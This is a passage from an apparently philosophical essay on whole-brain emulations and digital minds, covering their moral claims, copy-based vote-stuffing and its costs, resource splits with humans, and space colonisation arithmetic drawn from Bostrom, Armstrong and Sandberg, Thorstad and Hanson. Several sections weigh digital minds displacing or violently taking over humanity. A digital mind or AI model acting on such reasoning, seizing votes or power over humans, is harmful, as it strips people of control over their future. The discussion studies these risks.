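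Some digital minds might feel pleasures beyond any human's. Evolution may have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal matters nearly as much. Designers of digital minds wouldn't have to keep that imbalance, but an unedited emulation would still have it. Its advantages over humans would be that it could be copied, run faster and, once hardware improves enough, live at low cost.

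*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individuals with groups, since being numerous doesn't make any individual a super-beneficiary. The objection is fair, because each of a billion ordinary emulations would still have only an ordinary claim. But for a government with a fixed budget, their combined claims may have much the same effect as a super-beneficiary's.

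Simple utilitarianism implies that humans should hand over everything to emulations and perish once they are no longer useful. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* shows that similar arithmetic already creates a problem with insects. If each of the world's 10^19 insects can feel a millionth as much as a person, their combined capacity to feel is about 1,250 times humanity's. Anyone who wouldn't give the Earth to insects has some reason to doubt that adding up feelings settles who should have it.

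### Votes and stipends when copies are cheap

More modest principles also cause problems. Suppose a government divides $8 trillion a year equally among eight billion humans as a basic income, so each gets $1,000. If 792 billion emulations join them, everyone gets $10, which an emulation might be able to live on but would leave a human to starve.

Equal voting fails in a similar way. In a town with 900 biological humans and 100 emulations of different people, one emulation could make 1,000 copies of herself.

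| Rule | Total votes | Held by her and her copies |
|---|---|---|
| One vote per copy | 2,000 | 1,001 (just over 50%) |
| Copies share the original's vote | 1,000 | 1 (0.1%) |

Buying an election by running copies of an emulation to vote could be cheap. If each copy needs eight chips at $2 an hour each, running it for the ten minutes it takes to vote costs less than $3, and 10 million votes cost about $27 million. If each copy needed 20,000 chips, the same votes would cost about $67 billion.

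Shulman and Bostrom suggest sharing votes among copies and limiting reproduction. A government could issue a fixed number of permits, or require anyone who makes a copy to deposit enough money for its needs. If a copy costs $1,000 a year to run and investments return 5%, a deposit of $20,000 would support it indefinitely.

They test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans with the same powers. For example, if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, we would surely restrict births. This test is consistent with what they call substrate non-discrimination, the principle that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status whatever they are made of.

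Shared votes become harder to defend as copies become less alike. After 20 years in different jobs and families, the 1,001 emulations in the town would be very different people with a thousandth of a vote each. Each copy could earn a full vote after 18 years, as children do, but without limits on copying, this would only delay the takeover by 18 years.

### A small share for humans

Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 0.01% to humans and the rest to super-beneficiaries. To someone who wants the most total well-being, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom think ordinary humans might find the split more than 90% as good as having everything themselves, because digital minds would make the world so rich. Both sides should prefer the split to a coin toss that leaves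 the loser with nothing.

The timing matters a great deal, however. Suppose the world economy produces $120 trillion a year and the human population stays at eight billion.

| Size of the economy | Years to reach it if it doubles every 18 months | Yearly income per human from a 0.01% share |
|---|---|---|
| As today | 0 | $1.50 |
| 10,000 times larger | 20 | $15,000 |
| 1 million times larger | 30 | $1.5 million |

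Humans who received a fixed 0.01% of the economy would starve for most of the first 20 years. If the economy doubled only every 15 years, they would wait two centuries to reach today's average income. A guaranteed income would work better at first. It would take half the economy after one doubling but only 0.1% after ten.

Humans would also need the digital minds to keep the bargain once those minds had the power to break it. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold it. They defend shaping those minds' preferences partly by arguing that a programmer has to choose some preferences and has no obvious default. That defence fails for emulations, because the scanned person's character is the default. Choosing volunteers who already support the bargain would be more respectful than editing emulations of people who don't.

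*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that some legal rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power, though it also says rights could prevent massive injustice. The right to refuse a task for good reason, or to say it wants to leave its circumstances, protects an emulation without giving it control over anyone else, but unlimited copying with a full vote for each copy does give it that control.

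### Handover, displacement and takeover

Emulations could replace humans by agreement, by gradually pricing them out of land and work, or by force. The table shows what each view implies if the emulations are conscious and live well.

| View | Peaceful handover | Displacement | Violent takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | No loss | Bad only if the suffering outweighs the gains | Terrible at first, though later lives could outweigh it |
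| Claims of existing people | Wrongs nobody who freely agreed | Wrongs those who lose their livelihoods | A grave wrong that new lives can't cancel |
| Loyalty to humanity | A loss even if everyone agreed | A loss and usually an injustice | The worst case |
| Hanson on descendants | Ordinary change between generations | Much the same, if humans keep their property | Being a descendant is no excuse for killing |

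A purely impartial view could in principle excuse a massacre, which is a strong reason not to rely on it alone. Shiller avoids this problem by defending only voluntary extinction.

Real consent to a handover would be hard to get. A majority vote can't consent for the minority, and a generation that gives up control also decides for its children. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reports that many people in San Francisco consider yielding control to a benevolent AI one of the better outcomes, and objects that even optimistic visions leave little room for human self-determination. Emulated rulers would at least come from humanity, but most humans would still lose control of their future. A handover that people could reverse for several generations would be much easier to justify.

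Emulations could displace humans without anyone choosing that outcome. Farmers might sell land to data centre operators who outbid everyone else, food might become more expensive, and couples might have fewer children. Although every sale would be voluntary, people who owned nothing would suffer without having agreed to any of the sales.

Torres argues that humans and their successors couldn't coexist for long, because powerful successors would have no reason to keep beings who were useless and in the way. If humans needed only 0.01% of the resources of a vastly richer world, successors would give up very little by keeping them. But competition might favour successors who are unwilling to give up even that, so humans would be wise to secure their share while they still have the power to bargain for it.

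## How expansion into space changes the stakes

On Earth, energy, metal and room for cooling limit how many emulations can run. Emulations could leave Earth far more easily than biological humans, and a successor population that did so would find vast supplies of all three. So many future lives would then depend on the transition to digital successors that they could outweigh every other consideration.

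### Why emulations could travel so lightly

Biological settlers need air, food and living space for the whole voyage. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that a ship with several couples, life support and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes. Emulations could travel as stored data. The densest storage the paper considers is a diamond in which two kinds of carbon atom represent ones and zeros, at 5 × 10^22 bits per gram. One gram would hold about 60 million people at the paper's figure of 100 terabytes per brain, or 1.8 million at 3.5 petabytes, the figure behind the 2026 chip estimate. Nobody can make such a diamond, but researchers have stored a few megabits in DNA at about 1% of that density. At that density, a gram would still hold about 20,000 people at 3.5 petabytes each.

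A stored emulation uses no energy and doesn't age, so a voyage of a million years would be little harder than one of a thousand, provided the storage survives. On arrival, a small machine could mine an asteroid, build solar panels and computers, and start the emulations. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)* points out that digital people could live wherever computers can run, and that the galaxy has plenty of raw materials and energy for computers. Once a colony had a receiver, more emulations could follow as radio or laser signals.

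### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg were mainly interested in why we see no aliens if spreading through space is so easy. To show how easy it might be, they designed a project that uses only known physics, though much of its engineering is far beyond anything people can do today:

1. Robots on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels. They launch material into orbit around the Sun and turn it into more solar collectors, which beam back power to speed up the mining. If each batch takes five years to process, Mercury is gone in 31 years.
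2. Factories build replicators, machines that can copy themselves from the material in an asteroid. Armstrong and Sandberg assume a weight of 30 grams, partly because a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. A cautious design from 1980 weighed 500 tonnes.
3. Electromagnetic guns or lasers launch the replicators at other galaxies, so the probes carry fuel only for slowing down.
4. Each replicator that arrives builds its own collectors and launchers, then sends copies to the stars of its new galaxy.

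Slowing down takes most of the mass. A payload m that has to stop from speed v needs a launch mass of

M = m · e^(artanh(v/c) / (u/c))

where c is the speed of light and u is the speed of the rocket's exhaust. For nuclear fission, u is about 4% of c, so a 30-gram replicator travelling at half the speed of light needs a probe of more than 30 tonnes. The last two columns of the table show how long the collectors would have to run to power every launch.

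| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of a probe with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

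Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and intergalactic dust the weakest. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram would destroy a probe, and they calculate that about 31 probes must set out for one to reach the most distant galaxies. The number needed grows exponentially with the amount of dust, so ten times as much dust would raise it to about 700 trillion. They also assume a probe can pack itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre. Thirty-five tonnes of uranium that thin would form a needle 18 kilometres long, so the heavier probes would probably need shielding that the design leaves out.

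The six-hour figure is therefore optimistic. But the stakes would be enormous even if nobody ever reached another galaxy, because the Milky Way alone has about 250 billion stars. Probes could reach them at much lower speeds, at which dust does less damage.

### Bostrom's calculation

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost for every second that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. It gives one estimate for biological humans and another for people who run on computers.

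| | Biological humans | Emulated humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars | 10^13 | 10^13 |
| Operations per second available from each star | | 10^42 |
| Operations per second for each person | | 10^17 |
| People per star | 10^10 | 10^25 |
| People alive at one time | 10^23 | 10^38 |
| Lives lost per second of delay | More than 10^13 | About 10^29 |

The last row is based on a lifespan of a century, or about 3 billion seconds. Bostrom also assumes that engineers can build planet-sized computers around stars, that simulating people's surroundings takes little extra computation, and that the lives are worth living. To treat the unlived lives as a loss, he further assumes that each extra good life adds value however many others exist, and that a life's value doesn't depend on when someone lives it.

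On these figures, choosing digital minds multiplies the population by 10^15, but the comparison is uneven because the emulations use a star's whole output and the biological humans use almost none of it. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, calculates that the Sun's full output could support 2 × 10^19 biological humans, most of them presumably in artificial habitats. Emulations would then outnumber biological humans by about 500,000 to one. If an emulation needs the 10^22 operations per second of the 2008 roadmap's level 5, the ratio falls to about five to one. At level 6, biological humans would outnumber emulations by 200 to one.

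The case for a mostly digital future therefore depends on emulations needing few resources to run or being much easier to transport. Newberry's overall estimate of about 10^30 future lives comes mainly from scenarios in which most people are digital.

### Why safety outweighs speed

If every second of delay costs 10^29 lives, it might seem that humanity should hurry. Bostrom draws the opposite conclusion for anyone who wants to maximise total welfare. Suppose a settled supercluster would support people for T years, and the chance of reaching that future is p. A delay of D years that raises the chance by Δ is worthwhile when

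(p + Δ) · (T − D) > p · T

or, for small changes, when D is less than about T · Δ / p. If T is a billion years, one percentage point of extra safety is worth a delay of at least 10 million years. People still call lost value on this scale "astronomical waste", but according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, they now usually mean the cost of failed or flawed expansion rather than the cost of delay.

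Postponing emulation by ten years would lose only one hundred-millionth of a billion-year future. But during that time humanity would face its other dangers without whatever help emulations could give. If emulations could have removed a 1% risk of extinction per century, the delay would lower the chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points, roughly 100,000 times the loss from the delay itself. Bostrom's argument therefore supports whichever order of events is safest, whether or not that involves delay, and people disagree about which order that is.

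### What a small change in probability is worth

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a good population of emulations settles the supercluster, a 30% chance that biological humans do, and a 50% chance that nobody does. With Bostrom's figures, the expected number of people alive at one time is

0.2 × 10^38 + 0.3 × 10^23

A safety programme that raised the first probability from 20% to 20.1% would add 10^35 people to the expected total. That is about three trillion times the second term, so anyone maximising the total would choose the programme even if it eliminated any chance of a biological future.

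Now suppose the programme makes expansion by emulations 0.1 percentage points more likely, but nobody knows whether they would be conscious or live well. Let q be the chance that they are conscious and g the chance that, if so, their lives are good. Let b be how bad a bad life is compared with how good a good one is. The expected gain, measured in good lives at one time, is

G = 10^35 · q · [g − (1 − g) · b]

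| Chance of consciousness (q) | Chance that lives are good (g) | Badness of a bad life (b) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | | 10^35 |
| 50% | 80% | 1 | 3 × 10^34 |
| 1% | 80% | 1 | 6 × 10^32 |
| 50% | 40% | 1 | −10^34 |
| 50% | 80% | 10 | −6 × 10^34 |

Doubt about whether emulations are conscious reduces the expected gain from expansion but can't turn it into a loss, whereas doubt about whether their lives would be good can. If their lives have an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being bad, the expected harm of expansion exceeds the expected benefit when a bad life is more than four times as bad as a good life is good. Someone who trusts this kind of calculation should therefore try to make emulated lives better before trying to make expansion more likely.

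When an emulated civilisation was worth the same as a human one, replacing humans made sense only if emulations had at least an 84% chance of being conscious. If the emulated civilisation is 10^15 times as large, the same formula puts the threshold below one in a quadrillion. This is a disturbing result, because replacement would then be justified under the formula even if the emulations almost certainly felt nothing.

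### Tiny probabilities and Thorstad's arithmetic

Many people take such results as a reason to reject the method. Some philosophers would ignore extremely small probabilities, and others would give extra weight to avoiding bad outcomes. The trouble with ignoring small probabilities is that they add up. If a thousand separate precautions each prevent a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, someone who skips them all accepts a total risk of about one in a thousand. Ignoring tiny probabilities would also leave much of the case for safety intact, since nobody has shown that the chance of a good digital future is tiny.

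Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, accepts for the sake of argument that more good lives are better, but disputes the arithmetic. A civilisation that survives this century also has to survive every later one. To have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting a billion years, it would have to keep its risk of extinction below about two in a million per century. Many researchers who worry about existential risk put the risk this century at 15% to 20%.

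If the risk stays at r per century, lowering this century's risk by δ adds only δ/r centuries to humanity's expected future. At r = 20%, a reduction of one percentage point adds five years. At r = 1%, the same reduction eliminates this century's risk and adds a century, which is the most that safety work limited to this century can add. People who think the risk is high therefore have less reason to expect astronomical benefits from reducing it, unless they also think it will soon fall.

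Thorstad recalculates an estimate of 10^36 future lives in the Milky Way and gets 4 × 10^25 if the risk is 20% per century, or 10^28 if it is 0.1%. Those numbers are still huge, but he assumes the population is spread evenly over time, which is generous because settling the galaxy would be slow. Crossing it at half the speed of light takes about 200,000 years, and a civilisation with a 1% risk per century has roughly a one-in-500-million chance of lasting that long.

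Defenders of the original estimates reply that the risk may not stay constant. Colonies around distant stars wouldn't all die in one war or accident, so humanity might be in a brief dangerous period before a very safe one. Thorstad doubts this, but the defenders don't need to be sure of it. Even a 1% chance of permanent safety preserves 1% of the original value, which is still a very large number. Emulations would gain some of this safety from backups in many star systems, though backups offer little protection against a fault that every copy shares.

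Thorstad also objects that populations rarely grow to the largest size their surroundings could support. If global fertility settles at about 1.66 births per woman, one projection gives only 20 to 30 billion future births in total. Settlers might also take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on to the next star. If that star is five light years away, humanity would spread at 0.5% of the speed of light.

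Digital populations largely escape this objection. Thorstad observes that people could program them to value expansion, which would bring them much closer to the maximum population. Someone who values enormous populations might then protect digital populations even at the expense of human ones, a conclusion Thorstad leaves readers to judge. Unedited emulations might be as reluctant to leave home as most humans are, but copies of a single willing emulation could supply all the colonists.

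### Possible people and possible suffering

Anyone who gives no weight to merely possible people can leave out nearly the whole sum. Bostrom considers this view and finds that extinction would then be bad mainly because each living person would lose about 40 years of life, a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. He adds that some people alive now might live to benefit from space settlement if technology could extend their lives. On this view, speed matters as well as safety, and emulation could be one of the technologies worth hurrying. About 60 million people die each year, so if scanning were cheap and people survived it, a ten-year delay would mean that some 600 million people died before they could be scanned.

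Many people who see no duty to create happy lives still think it wrong to create miserable ones. For them, happy colonists add no value that could offset the suffering of others, so settling space with new minds could only make things worse. If one in a billion of Bostrom's 10^38 emulations lived in agony, that would be 10^29 people.

*The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay published by the Sentience Institute, distinguishes risks to the number of future individuals from risks to the quality of their lives, and proposes shifting some effort towards the second. It recommends ensuring that the future is worth living in before humanity colonises the universe. Bostrom assumed that any civilisation able to settle a supercluster could make its members' lives worthwhile. It probably could, but people who own emulations may still put the emulations' work ahead of their happiness.

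Distance would make abuse harder to stop. *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a ruler who reprograms a virtual world so that nobody inside can ever remove him from power. Outsiders could still break into the server or destroy it, unless it was light years from anyone who cared enough to intervene.

### Hanson's wildfire

Competition could also use up the resources that good lives would need. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who travel from star to star. Nobody can enforce property rights in unsettled systems, so the first to arrive in a system owns everything in it. He assumes that colonists differ in what they want and that the process continues long enough for selection to determine who is at the front.

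A colony at the front of the expansion launches many probes, and on average only one survives to found another colony. If more survived, some colonists could send faster probes, accept fewer survivors, and become the new front. Improving a probe's chance of survival is therefore worth almost any amount of resources. If one ordinary probe in a trillion survives, then one in a million survives among probes that suffer damage at half the rate, so a colony should be willing to spend up to a million times the resources on each of these probes.

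Hanson compares the race to colonise space to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the thick trunks standing. Colonists use whatever supports rapid growth and move on, and those who fall behind hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. Shulman lists this as a danger of competition between emulations, since resources spent on speed can't support lives worth living.

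Armstrong and Sandberg reply that Hanson's colonists evolve only because they travel in short hops. Crossing the Milky Way in steps of five light years takes about 20,000 generations of colonies, which gives selection plenty of time. The probes in Armstrong and Sandberg's scenario fly straight to their targets, so the furthest colony can be as few as two steps from the home civilisation. Emulations could spend the flight in storage, so their values wouldn't change on the way either.

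This is a good answer to Hanson's argument about evolution, but rivals could still race deliberately. *Space races* notes that the long-range design isn't optimised for speed and that competition within a civilisation might lead to other strategies. The speed of light limits how much a faster launch can gain. On a journey of 10 million light years, going from 80% to 99% of light speed saves about 2.4 million years, but going from 99% to 99.9% saves only about 90,000. Even a small lead could win a whole galaxy, though, so rivals might use up a lot of resources at home to get it. The winner would still have an almost untouched galaxy to live in, which is a much better result than Hanson's wildfire.

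### Agreeing before anyone leaves

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson writes that how our descendants treat the frontier will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. An interview published by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, suggests that humanity may want to settle some rules for all its descendants before people eventually become too dispersed to coordinate. Shulman expects emulations to try to form a singleton before dispersal makes that impossible.

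Dispersal could quickly put people out of reach. If a group left at 99% of the speed of light and its government noticed ten years later, a pursuer at 99.9% would need about 1,100 years to catch up. Armstrong and Sandberg add that the expansion of the universe could make a fast enough group permanently impossible to catch. A government determined to prevent escapes might therefore send "police probes" everywhere first, even if it had no other use for the territory.

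No small group can leave this way yet. Launching one 35-tonne fission probe at half the speed of light would take about 19 months of humanity's present energy use. If energy use doubled every 18 months, as the economy does in Hanson's growth model, a group that controlled a thousandth of the total could power the launch after about 16 years. A slower trip to a nearby star would need much less energy and could come sooner. In Hanson's colonisation model, however, colonists do better by waiting until growth at home slows, because a growing colony can launch more probes later.

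Those years might be the only chance to agree on basic rights for emulations, limits on copying, and who may claim a star. Armstrong and Sandberg's design would make such rules easier to keep, because it has so few steps that the founders could build the rules into every probe. But it could spread the founders' mistakes just as reliably, such as a treaty that let owners do as they liked with emulations, so colonists would need a way to correct the rules after they left. A century of negotiation would take up only a ten-millionth of a billion-year future, but the negotiators would also have to stop anyone from leaving before they finished.
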